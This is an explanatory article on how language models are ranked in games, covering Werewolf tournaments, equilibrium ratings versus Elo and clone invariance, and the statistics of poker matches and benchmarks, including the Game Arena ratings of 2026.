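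This shows which models were useful to have on a team, but a strong individual player would be useful even if it were not good at cooperating. To look for cooperation itself, the organisers ranked all 28 pairs of models by how often both members won while both members of another pair lost. The results were too close to interpret. The organisers suspected missing data, since 368 of the 756 entries in their comparison table were zero.

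Most of those zeros occur simply because two pairs that share a model can't be on opposite sides, so the method excludes those comparisons. Each pair shares a model with 12 others, which accounts for 336 of the 368 empty entries. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons lacked a result. More games might still separate the pairs, but missing results were not the main problem. This analysis did not find particular models that work unusually well together, although Werewolf may still require teamwork.

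### Spotting a mismatch between claims and votes

Kelly attributes the Gemini models' success to their ability to reason about what other players say and do over several rounds. In the announcement's example, a model notices that a player's public claims conflict with their voting record, then uses the conflict to win over its teammates. Bo creates such a conflict in the sample round by calling Ada suspicious but voting for Finn. To catch him, a model must remember the accusation, compare it with the vote, and persuade others that he did not simply change his mind.

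The complete record of a game can show that a model did this, but showing that the skill explains the ranking requires a comparison across models. The measurements by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not support that explanation. Their score for how precisely players identify others' roles was about 0.65 for every model, strong or weak, and a score for successful voting was close to its maximum of 1 for all of them.

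According to the organisers, capable models settle on a common target during the discussion because a player who votes against the group attracts attention, so the vote mostly reflects conformity. A model that has privately identified a werewolf may also vote for someone else to avoid revealing this. Both behaviours make voting records less informative, so a mismatch like Bo's may be rarer or weaker evidence than the announcement suggests. Gemini 3 Pro may be better than its rivals at exploiting such clues, but these scores don't show whether it is.

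Examples of good play are also easy to select, and viewers who discussed the highlighted games online pointed out less flattering examples. In one, a lone werewolf facing two villagers opened the discussion by confessing and asking them to vote it out. A random guess by the village would have missed the werewolf two times in three, so the confession threw away a strong position. In another, a Claude model forgot a rule, and the other players mistook the error for a lie and turned against it, although it was innocent. Such errors can decide a game without any skilled deduction by the winners.

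### Two earlier Werewolf benchmarks

In *Werewolf Arena*, an earlier and similar test, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) of Google Research ran a tournament between Gemini and GPT models with the same eight roles. The main difference is that their models bid for the next turn to speak, because people in a real discussion choose when to talk.

Bidding tests how well a model chooses when to speak, which a fixed order does not. A werewolf may do best by staying silent while two villagers accuse each other, and a Seer with urgent news needs to speak early. But bidding also lets a talkative model dominate, and its influence may then come as much from how much it speaks as from its arguments. Game Arena's official rules give everyone the same number of turns, which makes the models' contributions easier to compare but the conversation less natural.

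Foaster built on *Werewolf Arena* and changed more of the game. Its version has six players, two of them werewolves. The village has a Seer and a Witch, who has one potion to save a victim and one to kill a player. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. Foaster added the election because players otherwise have little to discuss on the first day, and candidacies and votes for mayor give them evidence straight away. Each day has three rounds of discussion, and a player who wants to speak must choose to attack, defend or analyse. Players answering accusations speak first.

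Guessing is less effective in the smaller group. After one killing, three villagers and two werewolves remain, so by the earlier calculation a village without special roles would win 2/15 of games, or 13%.

Foaster measures persuasion more directly than Game Arena does, by recording how each player intends to vote before and after every daytime message. If three players switch their votes to the same target after one speech, the speech probably persuaded them. Game Arena stores the models' private reasoning, which may contain similar evidence, but it ranks the models only by who won.

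The seating also differs in the games that Foaster describes, where one model plays both werewolves and another plays the whole village. Each win therefore belongs to one model, and Foaster can calculate separate Elo ratings for deceiving and for resisting deception. The drawback is that a model never has to work with an unfamiliar teammate. Two copies of the same model may also reason similarly, and Foaster found that a village of Qwen3 models caught a pair of Grok 4 werewolves partly because the werewolves defended each other in sync.

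The seven models Foaster tested played ten matches per pair, for a total of 210, and GPT-5 came first by a clear margin. The Decoder attributed the win to GPT-5's mastery of manipulation and strategic thinking. Foaster tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of the Gemini 3 models, so its result does not conflict with Game Arena's.

It is also a much smaller sample. Each model played 60 games, and if it was on the werewolf side in half of them, a model with a true win rate of 50% could score anywhere from about 32% to 68% as a werewolf by luck. Small samples of Game Arena's own Werewolf games can also produce unstable rankings. In random samples of 1,000 games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of about two loops in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, but they found none in the full set of 31,472 games.

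## How the equilibrium rating turns games into a ranking

A Werewolf game does not compare two models directly. If Gemini 3 Pro is the Seer and GPT-5.2 is an ordinary villager, they win or lose together. If GPT-5.2 is a werewolf instead, one wins and the other loses, but six other players also affect the result and the rules may favour one side. The table in Kelly's announcement therefore ranks the models by an "Equilibrium Rating".

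A simpler measure would be each model's win rate. Luck in the assignment of roles would hardly affect it over 31,472 games, though Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that it mixes such luck with skill. Over about 31,500 seats, a model's share of werewolf roles would usually stay within half a percentage point of 25%. The village won about 13 percentage points more often than the werewolves in the organisers' balance test, so this luck would shift a model's win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

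One objection to a plain win rate is that it weights each role by its number of seats. Half the players are ordinary villagers, so that role counts four times as much as the Seer, even if the Seer's games reveal more about a model.

### How a copy can change a ranking

Averages have a similar weakness with opponents, because they count every opponent equally, including near-duplicates. Suppose there are three models, where A always beats C, C always beats B, and B always beats A. Each model wins one of its two matches, so all three tie with an average score of 1/2.

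Now someone enters an exact copy of C, which draws with C. A wins two of its three matches, so its average rises to 2/3. B loses two of its three and falls to 1/3, while C and its copy each average 1/2. A is now first and B is last, although no model has changed and B still beats A every time.

Elo ratings have the same problem, because in a full round-robin they follow the average scores. Here they would put A 183 points above B and so predict that A will score 74% against B, even though A always loses to B.

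Developers are unlikely to enter exact copies of a model, but they often enter closely related ones. The eight Werewolf entrants included two Gemini 3 models, two Claude 4.5 models and two Grok models. A developer could also exploit the effect by entering extra versions of a model that does well against a rival.

Repeated test questions distort an average in the same way. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept releasing whichever model would top the Elo ranking on a fixed set of questions. Each simulated model was only a list of skill levels. Over 32 trials, the models came to specialise in the skills that the questions over-represented. When the developers chose models by an equilibrium rating instead, the models stayed more balanced.

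### Letting a game set the weights

An equilibrium rating replaces the equal weights with weights calculated from the results. In an imagined game, two people each secretly pick a model, and the person whose model beats the other's wins. Someone who always picked A would lose to an opponent who picked B, and any other predictable preference has a similar weakness. The safe policy is to pick A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. If both people do this, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

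A model's rating is its average result against that mix, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A meets C a third of the time and wins, meets B a third of the time and loses, and otherwise meets itself and draws. Its rating is 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 0, and B and C also get 0.

Adding the copy of C gives nobody a reason to pick that way of playing more often. The two people still pick A a third of the time and B a third of the time, and they divide the remaining third between C and its copy. The ratings are then:

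- **A:** 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 = 0
- **B:** 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0
- **C and its copy:** 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

All the models still tie. Liu and colleagues call this property clone invariance, and they work through the same case by adding a second Rock to rock-paper-scissors. Weak entrants don't distort the ratings either. If a model D lost to all the others, nobody would pick it. Its rating would be −1, and the other models would gain nothing from beating it.

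Balduzzi and colleagues introduced this method as Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It works well for two players with exactly opposed interests. With more players, or interests that partly coincide, a game can have several equilibria that give different ratings. Marris and colleagues note in *Deviation Ratings* (2025) that an earlier attempt to extend the method to such games lost the guarantee of clone invariance.

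### Adding a player who chooses the test

To rate chatbots on written questions, or prompts, Liu and colleagues added a third player. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. A judge scores the king's answer against the rebel's on a scale from −1 to +1. The king receives that score and the rebel receives its opposite. The prompt player receives the size of the score, whoever wins, which rewards finding prompts that separate the models. The rebel gets −1 for picking the same model as the king, which discourages both from settling on one favourite.

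With 17 models and 500 prompts, this game has at least 80 equilibria in which every player makes one fixed choice, and Liu and colleagues computed 128 more in which players mix their choices. To select one, they start with players who choose almost at random. They then make the players gradually more responsive to their payoffs and follow the equilibrium as it shifts. Except in very rare cases, this path leads to a single equilibrium.

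Copies could still influence the result through the random start, because a prompt that appears twice in a list is twice as likely to be selected. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the payoffs of all the options and give each group of identical options a single share.

The rating of a model m is what the king would gain by switching to it while the others keep to the equilibrium:

rating(m) = king's payoff with m − king's payoff at the equilibrium.

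No rating can be above zero, because if a switch brought a gain, the players would not be in equilibrium. The models the king already uses have a rating of exactly zero. Adding a copy of a model doesn't change the other models' ratings, because the copy has the same payoffs as the original and takes its weight from the original's share.

To test this, Liu and colleagues added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. Its Elo rank had dropped a long way after 250 copies, but it was still first by equilibrium rating after 500. When they added slightly altered copies, for which the method offers no guarantee, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers. This casts doubt on its first place, but not on the difference in how the two methods responded to the copies.

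### Game Arena's version

Game Arena's Werewolf rating builds on this method but is not identical to it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues define it as follows:

| | Liu and colleagues | Game Arena's Werewolf rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of the third player | A prompt | A role, such as the Seer |
| Payoff to a model player | A judge's preference between two answers | The difference between two models' win rates in that role |
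| If both pick the same model | The rebel gets −1 | Both get 0 |
| Equilibrium | Nash, or a form of correlated equilibrium, with a correction for copies | The correlated equilibrium with maximum entropy |

Players choose independently in a Nash equilibrium, but in a correlated equilibrium a mediator draws a role and two models from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part. No player can gain by departing from that part. Traffic lights coordinate drivers at a crossing in a similar way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoid the Nash equilibrium because it might put all its weight on the role that best separates the models, and noise in that role's results could then decide the ranking.

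The organisers choose the correlated equilibrium with the most entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. There can be only one, because a blend of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and if two tied for the most entropy, their blend would have more than either.

A small example shows how much the choice of equilibrium matters. Suppose there are only two models, X and Y, and two roles:

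| | Win rate as a werewolf | Win rate as the Seer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 60% | 55% |
| Y | 50% | 60% |

If the role player picks the werewolf and both model players pick X, nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. A model player who changed to Y would lose 10 points, and the role player gets nothing in either role while the two models are the same. X is therefore rated 0 and Y −10. Another equilibrium has the role player picking the Seer and both model players picking Y. Y is then rated 0 and X −5, which reverses the ranking. The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium falls between the two, with X rated 0 and Y about −2.0.

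If someone enters an exact copy of Y, Y's rating rises from −2.0 to about −1.5. X is still ahead, but the ratings have changed without any change to either model. Maximum entropy alone therefore doesn't guarantee clone invariance in this kind of game. Liu and colleagues found the same fault in their own three-player game, so they added the correction for copies. Game Arena's published definition has no such correction.

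Copies can also affect the Werewolf rating through the win rates, which come from games in which the other entrants filled the remaining seats. If Kaggle added several copies of a model that lies badly, villages would catch more werewolves, and the other models' win rates as villagers would rise. The equilibrium calculation takes those win rates as given, so it can't remove the effect.

Using win rates also discards information about which models do well against which opponents. Each model has a single win rate in each role, so the loop between A, B and C can't arise within a role. The loss is probably small here, since the full set of Werewolf games contained no loops between models.

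### Noise and confidence intervals

The X and Y example leaves out one step. Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replace each difference in win rates with a probability. They treat each win rate v as the centre of a bell curve and calculate how often a random draw from one model's curve would exceed a draw from the other's. They do this to give less weight to roles with noisy results.

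The published formula for the width of the curve, √(v(1 − v)), is the standard deviation of a single game. For win rates of 60% and 50%, it gives the better model a probability of only 56%. The width is close to 0.5 for any win rate near one half, regardless of the number of games. This step therefore treats the Seer's results almost the same as the ordinary villager's, which come from about four times as many games. If the formula accounted for the number of games, a ten-point lead would give the better model a probability close to 100% in either role.

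The published ratings are consistent with the formula as printed. They range only from 0.10% for Gemini 3 Pro to −6.78% for GPT-5 mini, whose rating would be much lower if the comparisons were near-certain. Its rating is therefore probably a shortfall in these softened probabilities rather than a difference in games won.

The organisers calculate the 95% intervals by bootstrapping. For each resampled set of games, they recalculate the win rates and solve for a new equilibrium, so the intervals account for variation in both the results and the equilibrium weights. They do not account for how the ratings might change under a different equilibrium method.

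The organisers count the equilibrium rating's tighter intervals as an advantage over Elo. The margin of error is only about 0.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro but more than 1 point for GPT-5 mini, and the definition of the rating may explain part of this difference. A model always scores zero against itself, so if the equilibrium often matches the leader with itself, the leader's rating will barely change from one resample to the next, even when its win rate does.

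Gemini 3 Pro's 0.10% is also slightly above the theoretical maximum. That maximum is zero, according to the documentation for Google DeepMind's *polarix*, the open-source software that the organisers cite for the method. The most likely explanation is that the computer finds the equilibrium only approximately, so the excess is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro beat it. Liu and colleagues, for example, let their Nash solver stop once no player could gain more than 0.001, or 0.10%.

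### What the rating gives up

An equilibrium rating is harder to interpret than Elo. The 27-point Elo gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash means that Gemini 3 Pro has an expected score of 54%. Their equilibrium ratings are 0.46 points apart, and no simple formula turns that into a chance of winning. The leader's rating would also stay close to zero even if every model became much better at Werewolf.

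The rating still depends on which models take part, because even full clone invariance applies only to copies of a model. Without C, the original three-model example has only A and B, and B always beats A. B's rating stays at 0, but A's falls from 0 to −1.

The organisers also chose what to reward. Their role player favours roles that separate the models, so a role in which all of them do equally well counts for little. This suits a ranking, which is meant to tell models apart, but it is less useful to a buyer who needs a model for one particular kind of task.

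For the eight models in the February table, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues got the same order from Elo and two voting methods as from the equilibrium rating. One of the voting methods, Copeland's method, counts how many rivals a model beats more often than it loses to.

Unlike a single Elo rating, the equilibrium method breaks a model's rating down by role. In *polarix*, the rating is the sum of the model's strengths and weaknesses on the separate tasks, measured against the equilibrium.

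## The poker benchmark and tournament

In poker, as in chess, two models play each other directly, so a win can be credited to one model. Luck makes the results harder to interpret, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for hours. A ranking means little until the models have played enough hands for the luck to even out. Google promised poker, along with Go, when it launched Game Arena in 2025. Kelly presents poker as a test of risk management, in which a model has to infer the opponent's cards and adapt to the opponent's style.

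### One hand, from the blinds to a bluff

In two-player Texas hold'em, the players compete for a pot of chips. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five community cards go face up on the table for both to use. The players bet in four rounds, before any community cards appear and after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). If neither player folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. If one folds, the other takes the pot without showing any cards.

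The players compete for a pot that starts with two forced bets, called the blinds. In the heads-up game, the dealer posts the small blind and the other player posts the big blind, which is usually twice as large. The dealer acts first before the flop and last in every later round. Acting last is an advantage because the player has already seen the opponent's action, so the players take turns as dealer.

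Suppose the blinds are 1 and 2 chips and both players have 200. Iris is the dealer and holds the queen and five of spades. Jon holds the king of hearts and the jack of diamonds. Iris raises to 6 and Jon calls, meaning he matches the bet, so the pot is 12. The flop is the king of spades, the eight of spades and the three of diamonds. Jon has a pair of kings. Iris has nothing yet, but a fifth spade would give her a flush, which beats a pair. Both check. The turn is the nine of clubs, which helps neither of them, and Jon bets 6.

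Iris has to pay 6 chips for a chance at 18, the 12 already in the pot plus Jon's bet. These are her pot odds. If there were no more betting, calling would break even with a winning chance of 6/(18 + 6), or 25%. She has seen six cards, and nine of the other 46 are spades, so her chance is 9/46, or 19.6%. On average, the call loses 1.3 chips:

9/46 × 18 − 37/46 × 6 = −1.3.

But another betting round remains. If a spade comes, Jon may call another bet, and Iris needs to win only about 7 extra chips in those cases to make calling now worthwhile. She calls, and the pot grows to 24.

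The river is the two of diamonds. Iris has no pair and can't win if the players compare cards. Jon checks, and she bets 24. This bluff risks 24 chips to win 24, so it makes money if Jon folds more than half the time. Jon has to put in 24 for a chance at 48, so calling makes money if more than a third of Iris's bets in this situation are bluffs. For a bet of b into a pot of p, the two thresholds are b/(p + b) for the bluffer and b/(p + 2b) for the caller.

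The thresholds also determine balanced play. In a simplified version, Iris has either an unbeatable hand or nothing. If a third of her bets are bluffs and Jon calls half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. Bluffing is therefore part of sound play. The mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann worked out a rationale for it early in the history of game theory, as *heads up limit poker is solved* (2017) recounts.

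Balanced play protects a player from exploitation, but it doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. If Jon folds 70% of the time, Iris should bluff whenever she can, because each bluff earns an average of 0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × 24 = 9.6 chips. Kelly has this kind of adaptation in mind. It is risky because Jon can start calling more often once he notices. A model therefore has to decide how much to trust its impression of the other player. It also can't look up the balanced strategy for the complete game, which has around 10^161 decision points.

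### Matches of 100 hands

Plomecka and colleagues describe the setup that Game Arena used in autumn 2026. Each model makes about 258 decisions in a 100-hand match, or 2.6 per hand. A pair of models can play up to 200 matches, compared with 40 games in chess. The organisers call these limits operational settings and did not derive them from a target level of precision.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it can adapt to an opponent only if the prompt contains the earlier hands. The token counts are strong evidence that it does. Claude Opus 5 used an average of 18,506 tokens per turn in poker, but only 844 of them were reasoning in the matches that Plomecka and colleagues examined. Most of the rest must be the prompt, which is far longer than the few hundred tokens needed to write out a single hand. In chess, reasoning made up three-quarters of the same model's tokens.

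Even with a complete record of the match, a model never has more than 99 earlier hands to learn from. Many of those end with a fold, without revealing whether the winner was bluffing. A match of this length therefore gives a model some chance to detect crude habits, such as folding to every large bet, but very little evidence about rarer situations like the one Iris and Jon reached on the river.

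The total for the February ranking is less certain. Big Al (2026), in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*, repeats a figure of 900,000 hands from the title of a video by Liv Boeree, one of the event's commentators. Ten models would play exactly that many hands under the autumn limits (45 pairs × 200 matches × 100 hands). This makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the February limits may have been different.

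### How much of a result is luck

Poker players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands, written bb/100. In the sample hand, the big blind is 2 chips. If Jon folds to the bluff, Iris wins the 12 chips he has put in, or 6 big blinds. If he calls, she loses 36 chips, or 18 big blinds. Suppose Iris is the better player and wins 5 bb/100 in the long run. That is 0.05 big blinds per hand, so one failed bluff cancels the expected profit from 360 hands.

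For scale, a player who folded every hand would lose 75 bb/100 to an opponent who never folded first. The player would alternate between losing half a big blind as dealer and a full big blind as non-dealer, an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

The uncertainty in a measured win rate depends on how much results vary and on the number of hands. If s is the standard deviation of results over blocks of 100 hands, the standard error is

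s/√(hands/100).

Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent* provides a way to estimate s. It lists SpinGPT, a language model trained for poker, as winning 13.4 bb/100 against a poker program over 30,000 hands, with a 95% margin of 12.9. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was about 6.6 and s was about 114. With that value, the margins for other numbers of hands are as follows:

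| Hands | Example | Standard error (bb/100) | 95% margin (bb/100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | One Game Arena match | 114 | ±223 |
| 3,800 | A small public tournament | 18 | ±36 |
| 20,000 | The most that one pair can play | 8 | ±16 |
| 180,000 | The most that one model can play against nine others | 2.7 | ±5 |

PokerBattle.ai, an earlier tournament unrelated to Kaggle, illustrates the second row. According to tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691. It played 3,799 hands at blinds of $10 and $20, so it won 48 bb/100. With a margin of 36, its long-run win rate could have been anywhere from 12 to 84 bb/100. This range is rough because the value of s comes from a different match. It is also somewhat too high, because the winner of a tournament has usually been luckier than average.

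Doug Polk, another commentator in February, had first-hand experience of the problem. In 2015 he and three other leading professionals played Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University. Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) reports that the program played 80,000 hands in two weeks, four times as many as Polk. Each professional's 20,000 hands are also the most that a pair of models can play on Game Arena. Carnegie Mellon University published the individual results, which are easier to compare after conversion at the match's big blind of $100:

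| Player | Result against Claudico | bb/100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bjorn Li | +$529,033 | +26.5 |
| Doug Polk | +$213,671 | +10.7 |
| Dong Kim | +$70,491 | +3.5 |
| Jason Les | −$80,482 | −4.0 |

All four players ranked among the world's ten best at this form of poker and faced the same program, yet their results differ by up to 30 bb/100. Skill may explain some of the difference, but each result has a margin of error of about 16 bb/100, so luck could explain much of it.

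Together, the professionals won $732,713, or 9.2 bb/100. Tuomas Sandholm, who directed the program's development, called this a "statistical tie". With s at 114, the usual 95% margin over 80,000 hands is about 8 bb/100, and the professionals' lead would fall just outside it. The lead is within the margin only if s was at least 132, which is quite possible because s depends on how the players bet. Two aggressive players who often put all their chips in will have much more variable results than two cautious ones.

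### Playing the same cards twice

Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck, but halving the error takes four times as many. Giving both sides the same luck takes fewer hands. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine* describes this method in a 2007 match between the poker program Polaris and two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Polaris played Eslami with the same cards that Laak held against Polaris, and the organisers added the two humans' results together. If Laak had a run of good cards, the program therefore had the same run at the other table.

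The 2007 match needed two humans because one person would have recognised the cards the second time. Two language models can play the match again with the seats swapped, since neither has any memory of the first one. Game Arena repeats the cards by reusing the seed, the number from which the software generates the random deal. If model A wins 40 big blinds with aces against B's kings, and B wins only 30 with the aces in the replay, A finishes 10 ahead over the two hands. That 10 is a better measure of the difference between the models than the 40. The swap also removes the advantage of acting last.

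Mirrored play helps less than this example suggests. Let X and Y be model A's results in the two matches, each with variance σ². If luck in one tends to reverse in the other, X and Y have a negative correlation, −r, and the variance of their average is

σ²(1 − r)/2.

The average of two unrelated matches would have variance σ²/2, so mirroring multiplies the width of the confidence interval by √(1 − r). Plomecka and colleagues found a factor of 0.900 for poker, so r is about 0.19. Mirroring therefore removes 19% of the variance, which narrows the interval as much as playing about 23% more matches would. It would remove all the variance only if A's two results always added up to the same total.

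The gain is probably modest because the same cards often play out differently. For example, one model may raise with a pair of eights where the other folds, so the community cards matter in one match and are never dealt in the other. The models' choices can also vary between runs, and mirroring can't cancel that variation.

A method called AIVAT can reduce the error more than mirrored play does, by adjusting each result for an estimate of how much of it was due to luck. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that AIVAT needs only a tenth as many hands for the same statistical significance. With the same number of hands, that would shrink the error to about 32% of its original size, compared with 90% for mirrored play. AIVAT needs a good estimate of what each situation is worth, which is easier to supply when one side is a strong poker program, as in their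 benchmark, than when two language models play each other.

### The tournament and ranking of February 2026

The ranking games came before the tournament. In Kelly's schedule, the top eight models on the poker leaderboard filled the bracket, so Kaggle must have had at least a provisional ranking by the time the broadcasts began on 2 February.

GPT-5.2 led the full ranking of 4 February. The tournament was a separate set of matches, so the ranking does not show who won that day's final. Kelly's updated announcement links to recordings of all three days but does not name the finalists or the champion.

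The bracket was unlikely to show which model was best. A model that beat each of the other seven by an average of 10 big blinds per 100 hands would have a large advantage by poker standards. If results over 100 hands follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 114 big blinds, that model would win a 100-hand match about 53.5% of the time and all three rounds about 15% of the time. Choosing the champion at random would give it a 12.5% chance. Even with 1,000 hands per round, its chance of winning all three would be only about 23%.

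The full ranking, which counts chips rather than matches won, is a much better guide. If each model played 180,000 hands, the margin of error on its win rate was about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and a gap of more than about 7 bb/100 between two models was unlikely to be luck.

### The ratings of October 2026

By the autumn, Game Arena had a second way to rank poker models. Plomecka and colleagues record each 100-hand match only as a win, a draw or a loss and fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, as in chess. Their poker data run to 8 October 2026 and cover 28 models, which played 29,932 matches, or about three million hands. These are the leaders and some of the other models discussed above:

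| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Cost per turn (US cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 439.2 | 417.5–457.9 | 21.65 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 417.3 | 403.2–433.1 | 11.19 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 412.4 | 395.9–430.8 | 14.98 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 379.1 | 367.1–391.9 | 26.20 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 376.7 | 361.8–390.9 | 1.39 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5 | 375.4 | 362.1–389.4 | 12.59 |
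| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 363.1 | 351.3–375.2 | 3.80 |
| 13 | o3 | 333.1 | 320.2–344.9 | 3.49 |
| 22 | Gemini 3 Flash | 297.0 | 281.9–312.1 | 1.27 |
| 27 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 187.0 | 157.4–213.2 | 4.43 |
| 28 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.0 | −76.0–65.9 | 2.95 |

OpenAI's models are fairly secure in the top three places. GPT-5.5, in third, leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 33 points, about three times the standard error of the difference if the errors in the two ratings are independent. The order within the top three is less certain. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points, or about 1.7 standard errors, and its expected win rate in their matches is only 53%.

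Google's models do far worse in poker than in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro is seventh of 39 in the chess ratings and 27th of 28 in poker. Its expected score against GPT-5.2 is 94% based on the chess ratings and 27% based on the poker ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and last in poker, 187 points below the next model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is last in chess but 18th in poker, where it comfortably beats both Gemini models. Poker clearly measures something different from chess, which supports Google's decision to add the game even though its own models rank low in it.

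Gemini 3.5 Flash's rating is too low for bad luck or slightly weak strategy to explain. Even a poor player should win some 100-hand matches through good cards, but the ratings imply that this model has only a 7% chance of beating GPT-6 Astra. Folding far too often could cause such regular losses, because it produces a small, steady loss that good cards can't make up. Repeated illegal actions could have a similar effect, since the harness turns them into checks or folds.

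Newer models aren't always better at poker. GPT-5.4 ranks ten places below GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks below both 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks seventh in poker but 25th in chess, and it costs about a tenth as much per turn as GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs about a sixteenth as much.

Eleven of the 39 models in the combined ranking have no poker rating, including the top three: Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. The October results therefore don't show whether Google's best models still trail OpenAI's at poker.

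### Counting matches instead of chips

The change from chips to match wins affects which models do well. A model that won 60 matches by 20 big blinds each and lost 40 by 50 each would win 60% of its matches but lose 800 big blinds over 10,000 hands, or 8 bb/100. GPT-5.2's first place in February and ninth place in October are therefore based on different measures. The field also changed, and seven of the eight models above GPT-5.2 in October belong to the later GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Claude 5 families.

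Ignoring the size of a win also loses information. If results follow a bell curve and two models are close in strength, the organisers need about 1.57 (π/2) times as many matches to detect a difference using wins and losses instead of chip totals. But ignoring size also prevents a few enormous pots from deciding the ranking. When chips are counted, a single hand in which both players bet everything can outweigh several matches of careful play.

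In the 2007 Polaris match, a 500-hand session counted as a draw unless one side finished at least 25 small bets ahead. Game Arena seems to count any lead as a win. None of the 200 matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was a draw, although some must have ended with the players only a few chips apart.

Luck also narrows the gaps between ratings. GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 66 points, so it should win 59% of their 100-hand matches. If the matches lasted 1,000 hands and the models played just as well, that share would rise to about 77% and the gap to around 214 points, under the same bell-curve assumption. A 66-point gap in poker can therefore reflect a larger difference in skill than the same gap in chess.

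Longer matches would be expensive. Poker accounted for a fifth of the episodes in the ten-game suite but 72.5% of the spending on model calls, or $1.04 million out of $1.44 million. An average poker match cost about $35, against $8 for a chess game, because both models had to read a long prompt more than 250 times.

### A cautious winner and an aggressive loser

Plomecka and colleagues also looked at how two models played. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82. Two equal players would produce a gap that large only a little more than 1% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. The organisers then went through 20 matches, which contained 2,000 hands and 11,661 actions:

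| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks and calls | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| Bets and raises | 29.4% | 49.6% |
| Folds (the remainder) | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| Reasoning tokens per turn | 1,819 | 844 |

Claude Opus 5 bet or raised in half of its actions. Strong hands are too uncommon to justify that, so many of these bets were probably bluffs or bets with mediocre cards. The sample hand suggests how GPT-5.6 Sol could profit. If half of an opponent's pot-sized bets on the river are bluffs, calling with a hand that beats a bluff wins 48 chips half the time and loses 24 the other half, for an average gain of 12. Against such an opponent, a player should call often and leave the betting to the opponent, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's figures.

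The action counts alone can't confirm this explanation, because whether a bet is sound or reckless depends on the cards. Researchers would have to compare each bet with the player's cards, which the stored records make possible. They could also check whether GPT-5.6 Sol called more often as a match went on. An increase would be evidence of the adaptation that Kelly describes, but if the rate was the same from the first hand, its style may just have suited this opponent.

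The difference in how much the models reasoned may be another cause. In poker, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more than twice as much reasoning per turn as Claude Opus 5. In checkers, which Claude Opus 5 won 4–0, Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 5,100 tokens of reasoning per turn in checkers but fewer than 900 in poker. More reasoning doesn't reliably improve results across models, but Claude Opus 5 may have played poker below its ability because it reasoned so much less.

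## How language models fare in other poker tests

Game Arena's poker rankings compare the models only with each other. A specialised poker program can serve as an outside reference, much as Stockfish does in chess.

Strong poker programs have existed for years. Claudico lost in 2015, but Libratus, a later program from Carnegie Mellon, beat four professionals in 2017. They played from morning to evening for 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes that Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours of computation (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables.

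### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

The March 2026 benchmark by Provost and colleagues tests language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program made by their employer, GTO Wizard, which offers poker study tools. The program approximates "game-theory optimal" (GTO) play, another name for the balanced style. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals usually win about 5 bb/100, presumably against other people.

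Each model plays 5,000 hands without tools. Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, and the model gets no record of earlier hands. Its instructions are to maximise its expected winnings and to give an action with a one- or two-sentence explanation. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, took 446 hours to play all 5,000 hands, or more than five minutes per hand, and cost $1,041.

### How AIVAT removes luck

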